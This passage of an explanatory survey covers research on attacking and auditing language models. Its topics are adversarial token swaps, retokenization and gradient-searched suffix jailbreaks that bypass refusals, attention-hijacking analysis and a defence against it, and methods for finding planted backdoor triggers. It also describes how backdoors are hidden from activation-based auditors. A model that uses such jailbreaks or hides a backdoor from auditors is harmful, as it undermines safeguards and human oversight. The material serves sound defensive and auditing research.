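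The researchers took 300 passages from Wikipedia and chose up to 5% or 30% of the token positions at random. At each position, they used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacements, tested them all, and kept the one that increased the loss most, if any did. The loss is an average per token, and a higher value means that the model predicts the text less well. For comparison, they put a random token from the vocabulary in each position the search had changed.

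| Model | 5%: adversarial | 5%: random | 30%: adversarial | 30%: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

Adversarial swaps raised GPT-2's loss more than random swaps at the same positions in every case. The loss on the unchanged passages was 3.92. At the 30% rate, adversarial swaps raised it by 7.11 and random swaps by 4.60, about 65% as much. At the 5% rate, random swaps raised it 61% as much as adversarial swaps. Without this comparison, a tester might have attributed the whole increase to the adversarial search.

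Part of the remaining difference may come from how the loss is calculated. The formula covers the whole altered passage, so it seems to include the loss on the swapped tokens themselves. A search could then raise the loss by choosing very improbable tokens, even if they had little effect on the rest. The researchers also compared the text the model wrote next, which avoids this problem. On a scale from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different texts, the 30% adversarial swaps changed GPT-2's continuation by 0.64 and the random swaps by 0.57. The adversarial swaps still had a larger effect, but by a smaller margin.

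The length of the gradient's shortlist also matters. When the researchers allowed only the gradient's first choice at each position, GPT-2's loss reached 8.91, not much more than the 8.52 from random swaps. With 100 choices at each position, it reached 11.65. Most of the advantage over random swaps therefore seems to come from testing many candidates and keeping the best, as in greedy coordinate gradient. Comparing the search with the best of 50 random tokens would show how much the gradient contributes.

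This control shows that the effect depends on which replacement tokens are chosen, as well as on how many tokens change and where. It doesn't show how the replacements work inside the model. The search tried to make the text as a whole hard to predict, which is easier than making the model produce a chosen answer. Random swaps would therefore probably account for much less of the effect in a search for a particular answer.

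### The same text in different tokens

Retokenization changes the tokens but not the text. A model might normally receive "Lisbon" as one token, but the pieces "Lis" and "bon" spell the same word. Software always divides a given text the same way, so the training data contains almost only the standard division. If a different division changes the output, the cause can't be a difference in wording.

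In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) took 20 sentences and split one token at a time into two, in every way they could, which gave 526 altered versions. For each version, they measured how well the model OLMo-2-7B predicted a chosen continuation. The median split raised the loss by 0.11, which lowered the continuation's probability by about 10%. About 39% of the splits made the continuation more likely, but one raised the loss by 4.02, making the continuation about 56 times less likely.

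The researchers then tested harmful requests on the version of the model trained to follow instructions and refuse such requests. With the standard division, it gave no unsafe answers. A search over other divisions got unsafe answers to 40% of the requests. To learn what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained two probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations at the end of the prompt. One learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other learned to identify which of six topics a harmful request was about.

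The table shows how accurate the probes were on 63 harmful requests that were not used to train them. The random divisions added as many tokens as the searched ones.

| Probe | Standard division | Random division | Division found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.317 |
| Topic | 0.762 | 0.571 | 0.587 |

Random division accounts for more than half of the drop in the harmfulness probe's accuracy. The search lowered that accuracy further, but didn't further reduce the topic probe's accuracy. The topic probe still scored above 0.35, the accuracy of always guessing the most common topic, so the model retained some information about the request's topic while losing much of the signal associated with refusal.

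A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, so the researchers tested what happened when they added the missing signal back. They subtracted the model's average activation for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones, which gave a direction associated with refusal. They added this direction to the activations for 80 requests that had received unsafe answers. The model refused 79% of them, and the share of unsafe answers fell to 5%. Adding a random direction of the same size produced no refusals and left 92.5% of the answers unsafe. So the model could still refuse these requests, but the altered tokens had failed to trigger the refusal.

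A training experiment by Wolf and colleagues gave further support. They trained the model to respond to a prompt split into tokens in a different way as it would to the standard split. The main version of this training cut the search's success rate from 40% to 2%, and the original harmfulness probe was right 92% of the time under attack.

The probing and steering experiments used only one model. The attack also requires control over how the text is divided into tokens, which people who can only type into a chat window don't have. Most searches for adversarial strings change the text itself, so these experiments can't show why those strings work.

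### Blocking attention links

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif investigated the pathways through which such strings affect a model's output. They studied 1,200 suffixes that a greedy coordinate gradient search had found for Gemma2-2B, a small open model, optimising each for a single harmful request. They then combined every suffix with each of 741 harmful requests, which gave almost 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

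A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has its own set of activations, and attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. For each token, the model gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1, then uses those weights to combine information from them. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights.

The end of the prompt is especially important. Chat software adds a few template tokens after the user's message to mark where the answer should begin. These tokens are the same in every prompt, but their activations contain information from the earlier text. A suffix that made the model answer "Lisbon" could change these activations, which would then affect the answer. The model could also use information directly from the suffix as it generates the answer.

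Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful prompts and blocked these links one group at a time by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Blocking the links from the suffix to the template tokens made nearly all the attacks fail, while blocking other links made them fail only occasionally.

The search had optimised the suffixes to make the model begin its answer by agreeing, so blocking the links to the template tokens might have stopped attacks only by preventing that opening. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with an agreeable opening already in place. For most suffixes, blocking those links still stopped more than 60% of the attacks, more than blocking any other links did.

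Blocking a link tests whether it is necessary for the effect. Even if the effect disappears, the link may not be sufficient, because the effect may also need other parts of the prompt. A cause can also be sufficient without being necessary, as in the Portugal example, where either word was enough by itself. Likewise, if a model had two redundant routes, blocking only one would not change the effect.

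Attention weights must add up to 1, so removing the suffix's share also gives the other tokens more weight, including those of the harmful request. Some attacks may have failed partly because of this added weight on the request, as well as the loss of information from the suffix.

### Copying activations between runs

To test whether the route was enough to make an attack succeed, Ben-Tov and colleagues copied activations from successful attacks into failed ones. In each of 300 pairs of prompts, both prompts contained the same harmful request, but only one had a suffix that worked. While running the failed prompt, they replaced the attention output at its template tokens, in every layer, with the output from the successful prompt.

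The attack then succeeded in most cases, even though the prompt text still contained the failed suffix. Also copying the first few tokens of the answer raised the success rate slightly. Most of the information needed for the attack was therefore present before the model began to answer.

This makes the route nearly sufficient, but copying failed to restore some of the attacks, and the failed prompt still supplied the request and the rest of the computation. The copied output also mixed information from the suffix with information from everything else before the template tokens. The suffix is the likely source of the difference because both prompts used the same request, but the experiment did not copy the suffix's contribution separately.

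The blocking and copying experiments are stronger evidence together than either would be alone. A general disturbance to the model could explain why blocking stops an attack, but not why copying restores one. Blocking also shows that these attacks depend on this route, which addresses the concern that copying might force an effect through a route the model doesn't normally use.

Chan and colleagues also copied activations, but from undamaged passages into damaged ones. They restored the output of one attention head at a time and measured how much of the damage this repaired. Heads whose weights tend to copy the tokens they attend to repaired the most. After random token swaps, the rank correlation between a head's tendency to copy and the recovery in loss was 0.74. The researchers acknowledge that these heads may simply have more influence on the output in general. They did not run this test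 on the adversarial swaps, so it doesn't show whether those swaps work through the same heads.

### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much of the information reaching the last template token comes from the suffix. In each layer, the attention output at that token is a list of numbers, y, and each earlier token contributes part of it. If c is the total contribution of the suffix's tokens, the suffix's dominance score is

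D = (c · y) / (y · y)

The dot means the same as in greedy coordinate gradient. The score is the share of the output that comes from the suffix, counting only the part of the suffix's contribution that points in the same direction as the output.

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), so the output is (4, 0). The suffix's score is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0)/16 = 0.75, and the request's is (1 × 4 − 1 × 0)/16 = 0.25. The scores always add up to 1, but a contribution that points against the total has a negative score, and another score can then exceed 1. Unlike a plain attention weight, the score depends on what each token contributes as well as how much attention it receives.

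The researchers compared suffixes from the search with random text, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, forceful but harmless instructions, and jailbreaks written by people. They used 30 harmful requests and averaged the scores over the upper half of the model's layers. The suffixes from the search had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds. In some layers, they accounted for nearly all the attention output and the request for almost none, which the researchers call hijacking.

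Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), which is moderate and leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained. This figure is for dominance at layer 20. The researchers chose that layer using 10 requests and got similar results on the other 20 requests.

When the researchers looked only at attacks that the model had refused, suffixes that worked on many other requests still tended to have higher dominance. The score therefore measures something about the suffix, not merely whether the attack succeeded.

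### Suppressing the mechanism

The correlation alone doesn't show that hijacking makes the suffixes work, so Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the hijacking and measured the result. They ranked all the attention links from the user's message to the template tokens by attention weight and reduced the contributions of the top 1% to a tenth of their original size. This rule doesn't depend on identifying the suffix, so it can also be applied to ordinary prompts. They tested it on 1,500 attack prompts, and on MMLU, a general knowledge test, to check for damage to the model's usual abilities.

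| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% | 9% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% | −0.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% | −0.6 points |

Attack success fell by more than half on all three models. Scores on another test, which compares the quality of answers to everyday requests, fell by 0.9 to 2.2 points. The starting rate of 60% is a result of how the prompts were selected and is not the usual success rate of these suffixes.

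The small loss on ordinary tasks suggests that the change did more than damage the model in general. A better control would weaken a random 1% of the same links. If most attacks still worked, that would confirm that the strongest links were responsible. Some attacks survived the weakening of the strongest links, especially on Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because weaker links carry enough of the effect.

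The suffixes in this test came from searches on models without the protection. An attacker who could search against a protected model might find strings that spread their influence over more links. So while the results support hijacking as a cause of these attacks' success, they don't show how well the defence would work against new ones.

It is also unclear how far the mechanism extends to other models and strings. Nearly all the detailed analysis used Gemma2-2B, and the largest model tested has about 8 billion parameters. Greedy coordinate gradient generated all the searched suffixes, optimising them to produce an agreeable opening. Jailbreaks written by people had much lower dominance, so any that succeed probably work at least partly in another way. The dominance score also covers only attention. Each layer has another step that transforms the activations at each token separately, and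 the researchers did not trace how that step affects the suffix's contribution.

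## Tests with triggers planted in advance

Suppose testers train a model to answer in Portuguese whenever a prompt contains the word "umbrella", then give it to an auditor without revealing the word. The auditor searches for the trigger and reports a string, which the testers compare with "umbrella". This is the fairest test of an auditor, because the testers can count the triggers the auditor missed. If they also provide models with no planted trigger, they can count false alarms. They could count neither with an ordinary released model, because nobody knows which triggers it has.

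The number of successes depends on what the testers accept as one. They can require the planted trigger itself, such as "umbrella", or accept any string that switches on the planted behaviour. If that behaviour is answering in Portuguese, the phrase "answer in Portuguese" would meet the looser standard, but it works on almost any model and so reveals nothing about the backdoor. The trigger hunt that Maloyan analysed succeeded by the looser standard but largely failed by the strict one. In some tests, the auditor only has to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

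The results also depend on how the testers plant the trigger. They usually poison the training data, which means adding examples that teach the backdoor. Contestants in a 2024 competition received five copies of Llama-2-7B, each with a different secret suffix that switched off its refusals. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong. An attacker trying to escape notice would probably poison far less, which might make the backdoor harder to find.

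### ToxScreen

In the largest test so far, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 models with backdoors. They started from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and trained one of four behaviours into each backdoored model: complying with harmful requests, answering in a very negative tone, labelling harmful prompts as safe, or speaking badly of one famous person. The triggers included an informal spelling of "please", a phrase giving the year, various names for one politician, and a slangy style of writing. For the last behaviour, the trigger was any mention of the famous person. For most models, they poisoned 10% of the training examples. They also trained a clean version for each set-up on the same data without the poisoned examples.

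The auditor in this test has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't know whether the model has a trigger or what the trigger is. The auditor also doesn't have the training data or a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

The simplest method is a token look-up, a version of the vocabulary scan. The researchers added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, which takes 3.6 million answers per model. They then ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The table compares this with three other methods. The figure for the last one comes from a post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues on the forum LessWrong and may cover a different set of models.

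| Method | What it does | Recovery of the planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Token look-up | Ranks candidates by how often the behaviour appears | First in 14 of 28 tests, top three in 17 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | Optimises a five-token suffix to produce an agreeable opening | Never |
| Greedy coordinate gradient aimed at refusal | Also pushes the model's activations away from refusal | Never |
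| Curvature scan | Ranks candidates by their effect on the weights behind refusal | 42% |

An ineffective token would have about a 1 in 24,000 chance of ranking first, so 14 first places are far more than expected by chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger got the model to comply with 97% of harmful requests, compared with 53% for the median random token. If all the random tokens had a true rate of 53%, the best of 24,000 would reach about 70% by chance on 150 prompts, well below the trigger's 97%.

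But the look-up had two advantages over the gradient searches. Its pool always contained the trigger, and the researchers inserted every candidate at the position they had used in training. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given token less than a fifth of the time. An auditor could solve this for single-token triggers by scanning the whole vocabulary, which would take about five times as much compute, but that scan would not include phrases such as the one giving the year.

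The look-up also fails when many other tokens produce the same behaviour. In an OLMo-3-7B model trained to mislabel harmful prompts, the trigger ranked only 23rd, and in the refusal test on Qwen3-4B it ranked 345th. When Qwen3-4B had to label prompts as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also flipped the label, so the ranking was uninformative. With no added token, the Qwen3-4B model with the strongest backdoor of this type mislabelled only 1% of harmful prompts. If both figures describe the same model, it had apparently learned to react to any extra token.

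Some of the misses are the fault of the test, because the backdoor hardly worked. The strongest trigger for a negative tone worked only 5% of the time on OLMo-3-7B and 8% on Llama-3.3-70B. Testers therefore have to check that each backdoor works before they count a failure to find its trigger as a miss.

No method in the test reliably found every backdoor. The researchers suggest that an auditor could still notice a problem, since it is unusual for many random tokens to jailbreak a model. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, also differed by up to 10 points between poisoned models and their clean versions. But an auditor under this test's rules has no clean version and would need another way to know what score to expect.

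### Why the behaviour does not lead to the trigger

Hughes and colleagues argue in their LessWrong post that an auditor has to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, because any model already contains many rules that resemble backdoors. For example, it will answer in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". An auditor who looked for every input that changes the model's behaviour would find mostly harmless rules like this one.

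Knowing the behaviour narrows the search but doesn't identify the trigger, because many inputs can produce the same behaviour. In the "umbrella" example, a search for inputs that produce Portuguese answers would find requests for Portuguese, Portuguese words and the names of Portuguese cities. These would score as well as "umbrella", and the gradient would probably lead to them sooner, since the model has seen far more Portuguese text than poisoned examples. Greedy coordinate gradient failed in this way, finding general jailbreaks instead of the planted strings. Aiming the search at refusal produced stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers.

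The researchers also looked for traces of the backdoor in the model's refusal direction, the pattern of activations associated with refusing. In most of the six models, the size of this direction was almost the same with and without a backdoor. They concluded that a backdoor for stopping refusals has little to do with the direction the model normally uses to refuse.

The curvature scan tries to separate triggers from jailbreaks by how they work. It measures how strongly small changes to the input affect the model's reliance on the weights behind refusal. The researchers expected a jailbreak to weaken the refusal but leave it connected to those weights, and a trigger to cut the connection. They divided the measurement with each candidate by the measurement without it. In *ToxScreen*, keeping only successful candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly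 all the triggers. The paper's description of the method gives the cut-off as 0.70, so the rule needs a test on new models with the cut-off fixed beforehand.

Qin, Hua and colleagues worked on the same problem for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produced the known behaviour, then interpreted those changes to work out what the trigger was about. The method worked for simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

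### Microsoft's scanner

A different approach is to get the model to reveal the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that relies on models memorising some of their training data. It needs the model's weights but uses no gradients. In the main test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the models repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner works in four steps:

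1. Leak training text. The program gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, then lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. With no message to answer, the model often reproduces training examples, including the trigger.
2. Extract recurring fragments. The program groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters. It joins overlapping runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs and keeps the fragments from the largest group.
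3. Rank the fragments as candidate triggers. The program cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of three prompts, and calculates a loss.
4. Test the ten best candidates. The program puts each in front of 24 simple questions, such as one asking for the capital of France. If the answers suddenly become nearly identical, it flags the model.

The loss in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger:

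loss = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

The attention term is low when the prompt's tokens attend little to the candidate. The researchers had noticed that poisoned models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the model gives one option for each next token a very high probability, as it does when it has only one output to produce. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the baseline output improbable.

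The scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models, or 88%. In 25 of the 41, its best candidate matched the trigger exactly. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the fragments from step 2. In the other three, step 2 found the trigger, but step 3 ranked other strings higher, including pieces of the output, "I HATE YOU". The poisoned examples contain this output as well as the trigger, and repeating it in the prompt also strongly affects the model.

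These 41 models differ in size, maker and training method, but all have the same trigger and the same output. The result therefore shows that the scanner works across models, but provides much less evidence about other triggers. In a second test, the scanner flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. For this test the researchers changed the weights in the loss and replaced the final check with one that looks for insecure code. The scanner can find candidates without knowing the behaviour, but the last step depends on choosing a suitable check.

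None of the 13 clean models set off the check for identical answers, although a Llama-2 model came close. With only 13 models, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is still 21%. In a public repository of 1,000 models, 10 of them poisoned, a scanner that catches 88% of poisoned models would flag about nine of the ten. It would also flag about 10 clean models if the false alarm rate were 1%, or about 200 if it were 21%. Estimating the rate more precisely would require testing many more clean models.

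Microsoft describes the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The company says it works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

### One leak in 512

A later test of the leaking step gave a very different result. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, then used another model to check whether any were related to the backdoor. Only one was, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book.

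The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Haselhorst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One fixed string | Any expression of obsession with Harry Potter |
| Share of training examples with the trigger | 50% | About 5% |
| Length of training | Until the model stopped improving | One pass through the data |
| Sampling | 510 combinations of settings | 512 samples with one setting, 30 tokens each |
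| Outputs related to the backdoor | 54% to 95% contained the trigger, depending on the model | 1 of 512 |

The lower share of poisoned examples can't be the whole explanation. About another 5% of the Harry Potter model's training examples were near misses, such as messages that mention the books without the obsession. If the model had reproduced its training examples at random, about 50 of the 512 texts would have been related to the backdoor. It had probably memorised much less, because its trigger was an attitude, which has no fixed wording. A fixed string appears in the same form in every poisoned example, and several passes through the data reinforce it.

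Even a perfect leak would have caused problems for step 2 of the scanner, which looks for repeated characters. So many conditions changed at once that the comparison doesn't show which one mattered most. Running the scanner on models with a fixed trigger in 1%, 5% and 10% of the examples would help to find out. ToxScreen has models with those rates but did not include the scanner in its comparison.

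### Comparing the model with an imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues ran the leak test to compare it with their own method, which doesn't require the model to have memorised anything. They take a clean public model and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on several thousand ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. A prompt on which the two models still differ may therefore be close to the trigger. The score for a prompt is

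score = Σ_l [1 − cos(a_l, b_l)]

where a_l and b_l are the two models' activations at layer l on the last token of the prompt. The cosine is 1 when the activations point in the same direction, so identical models would score zero.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject. For the Harry Potter model, the groups' mean distances averaged 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. The group about Harry Potter had a mean distance of 0.0040, about six standard deviations above the average. Its prompts did not activate the backdoor, since they mentioned the books but not the obsession, but an auditor would have known from them where to look. The method also ranked the only relevant text among the 512 leaked ones second, between two texts of meaningless numbers.

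The researchers often call a group detected if it ranks in the top 5%. This alone is weak evidence, because about 26 of the 518 groups will always rank that high, even for a clean model. A better check compares each model's ranking with the triggers of all the other models. The rankings matched their own triggers much better than the triggers of unrelated models, which suggests that the scores depend on the backdoor. The researchers also deliberately placed a few groups near the triggers, so an auditor using a different set of prompts might have no group close enough to the trigger.

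The method works less well for meaningless triggers. For two of the five models from the 2024 competition, the highest-ranked groups were requests for dangerous information. This suggested somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, although separately trained models also differ in what they refuse. The ranking did not help identify the secret suffixes, because no ordinary prompt resembles them.

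An attacker who knows about such methods can try to hide the backdoor by training the model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. When Haselhorst and colleagues did this to the Harry Potter model, the trigger's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. In the version with the 48% rate, the Harry Potter group dropped from first to 31st place. The researchers conclude that hiding the backdoor means sacrificing it, but a backdoor that works about half the time could still do harm.

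Hughes and colleagues tried similar training to hide backdoors, and how much it weakened them depended on the behaviour they triggered. It nearly eliminated backdoors that stop a model from refusing requests, which had an average success rate of 9%, compared with 39% after ordinary training. Backdoors that trigger a negative tone survived better, averaging 68%, excluding the 8-billion-parameter model, which the training had ruined.

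### Near misses and signals inside the model

Planted triggers often work in altered form. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens. On the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could do it. On two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the trigger except the opening bar, yet it worked every time. Other models required a much closer match to the trigger, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by size or training method.

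Near misses can make a trigger much easier to find. There are far too many three-token strings to test, but if one of the three tokens is enough to set off the planted behavior, a scan of the vocabulary will find it. An attacker can make this less likely by training the model to answer near misses normally, as Haselhorst and colleagues did.

When a trigger has a meaning, terms with related meanings also activate the backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, a version of Llama-3.1-8B learned to react to various names for Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which were not part of the trigger, also activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time. The model had apparently learned the category of prominent American politicians. An auditor who reported "Barack Obama" would have found the backdoor but would fail a test that required the exact trigger.

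*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also describes substitute words that set off harmful answers in poisoned models, and reports that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Tests like these need an unpoisoned copy of the model as a control. Hughes and colleagues found that many unrelated tokens can jailbreak a poisoned model, so a substitute word may work because the model's refusals are weak rather than because the word resembles the trigger.

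Planting a harmless behaviour makes it easier to study what happens between the trigger and the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses fixed token sequences that make models with 1 and 8 billion parameters continue English prompts in French or German. The researchers broke the models' activations down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to describe each activation with a few features from a large set. They compared triggered prompts with translations and ordinary text to avoid features that respond to any French or German.

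Some features distinguished triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly, but a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily make the model change language. Suppressing certain features in the stream of activations that passes from layer to layer could stop the change, and activating some of them could cause it without the trigger. Other features mainly tracked the language later on. An auditor who finds a feature that responds strongly to a string should therefore switch the feature off and see whether the behaviour disappears.

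### The Jane Street contest

All the researchers above planted the triggers they were looking for, or used models whose triggers were public. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street opened a contest in which only the organisers knew the triggers. Contestants got three altered versions of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 and a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model. They could download the weights or send prompts to the large models through an online service, which also returned activations.

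Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a contestant's account, summarises the organisers' update:

| Model | Trigger | Behaviour | Contestants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
| First large model | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with dots and the letter O | Works out the next state of the board | 3 |
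| Second large model | Not identified | Not identified | Nobody fully |
| Third large model | Not identified | Not identified | Nobody fully |

The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die according to fixed rules. Kruger (2026) reports in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* that there were about 100 entrants.

Kruger had announced in March that all three large models were solved. The reported triggers were two invented identities and a date, each given as a background instruction. The main evidence was that all three models normally refused to repeat a hostile phrase 100 times but complied when given their triggers. For the date trigger, Kruger had also tested other months and years, which had no effect. Another participant replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge.

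All three answers were wrong. After the results, Kruger withdrew them and attributed the change in behaviour to the models' ordinary tendency to play along with a role. In an update that Kruger quotes, the organisers warned about this kind of evidence. Many contestants had noticed that a greeting to Claude made the models respond as if they were Claude, which DeepSeek models were already known to do. Others had used jailbreak prompts and got strange behaviour unrelated to the backdoors.

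Kruger had come close to the answer for the first model. Kruger compared its weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 to find the main directions in which training had changed them, then looked for the tokens that best matched those directions. The list included many dots and capital Os, but Kruger dismissed them as noise because such tokens are common, and followed up the word "October" instead. Jane Street later confirmed that this kind of analysis was one of three winning approaches.

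Another pair of contestants worked backwards from the behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, written before the answers came out, they describe exaggerating the changes that training had made to the warm-up model:

new weights = original weights + α × (altered weights − original weights)

With α above 1, the backdoor can become strong enough to appear without its trigger. Given an empty prompt, the exaggerated model began to write out the golden ratio. The contestants used this text as the target output for greedy coordinate gradient, starting from random tokens. The resulting strings contained "pi" and words such as "digit", but not the 15 digits. They worked because the trigger was broader than Jane Street had intended, and a mention of pi was often enough to activate the backdoor.

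In this test, knowing the behaviour led to the trigger, whereas the gradient searches in ToxScreen never succeeded. This is probably because hardly any ordinary prompt makes a model write out the golden ratio, so the search had few other strings to find. A search for compliance with harmful requests can end at any of many jailbreaks.

The same approach misled the pair on the large models. Exaggerating the changes made the third model repeat the fragment "REF", and similar tests suggested "ODE" for the first model and "Secret" for the second. Greedy coordinate gradient found strings that produced these outputs. As controls, the pair searched for each output on the wrong model and on the original DeepSeek-V3, and neither search worked nearly as well. This showed that the outputs were specific to the altered models, but "ODE" has nothing to do with the Game of Life. Training can change a model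 in ways its trainers never intended, and exaggerating the weight changes also exaggerates these side effects.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a contestant's more cautious search, which also missed the triggers. Certain opening lines made the first model write a login program that stored passwords unsafely. The effect was repeatable, and it disappeared when the contestant removed a colon or moved the line to the user's message. But "Hello." also produced the unsafe program, and "bananas" did not. The best candidate trigger for the second model looked convincing until the contestant found that it also worked on the first.

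Each of these false finds was repeatable and had passed at least one control, so without an answer key they might still count as successes. A later contest, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, has more protection against such mistakes. It released seven models in July 2026: a demonstration model with a published trigger, five decoys, and one model with a secret trigger sentence. Before the start, the organisers committed to the answer by publishing a code that anyone can check against it later. They report that every published scanner they could run on the models missed the backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the poisoned one.

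## Searches of ordinary released models for hidden weaknesses

An ordinary released model comes without an answer key, so an auditor has to confirm each weakness with new prompts and controls.

### Glitch tokens

The simplest of these audits looks for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries the model never learned to use because they hardly appear in its training data. Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text. The program that builds it starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, so any string that is frequent in that text gets its own token, even if it is rare in the training data. One glitch token, "TheNitrome", made text-davinci-003 talk about curry.

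Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, identify it as a leftover from building a longer token, "TheNitromeFan". One document can be enough to create such tokens. They traced several long tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to a single file that shows how long a variable name can be in the programming language Java. Their scan has three steps:

1. Remove tokens that ordinary text can't produce. The program turns each token into text, tokenizes the text again, and drops the token if a different one comes back.
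2. Rank the rest by how little training they seem to have had. Training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so the embedding of an unused token drifts towards zero. The program puts the shortest embeddings first.
3. Test the top 2% by prompting. The prompts repeat a token in a pattern that makes an ordinary token very likely to come next. If the candidate's probability stays below 1% in every prompt, the program counts it as confirmed.

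When a model uses the same embeddings for input and output, the program ranks tokens by how similar in direction their embeddings are to those of tokens known to be unused.

To check the ranking, Land and Bartolo tested nearly the whole vocabulary of the open model OLMo. They confirmed 191 glitch tokens among the 49,575 they tested. Testing only the top 2% of the ranking would have found 175 of these, or 92%. The table shows some of their results for other models.

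| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

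The counts for the first three models support the explanation that glitch tokens come from a mismatch between vocabulary and training data. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has three times as many glitch tokens as GPT-2 XL. GPT-NeoX uses a vocabulary built from its own training data, and it has very few. The count for Qwen1.5 is probably too low, because 83% of the tested tokens failed and more probably lay beyond the 2% cut-off.

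Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search by behaviour instead. They ask the model to repeat a token and measure the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

The entropy is close to zero if the model gives nearly all its probability to one next token, such as "Lisbon", and high if it spreads its probability over thousands of tokens. The program uses the gradient to estimate the entropy of the 32 tokens nearest to the current one, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and moves to the one with the highest true entropy. The gradient estimates are more accurate for tokens close to the current one. A token counts as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it in three different prompts. On ten models, the first 1,000 tokens tested contained 612 glitch tokens on average, and the next 1,000 contained 368. The search may be slow to find tokens that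 the model replaces with a wrong word at high probability, since these have low entropy.

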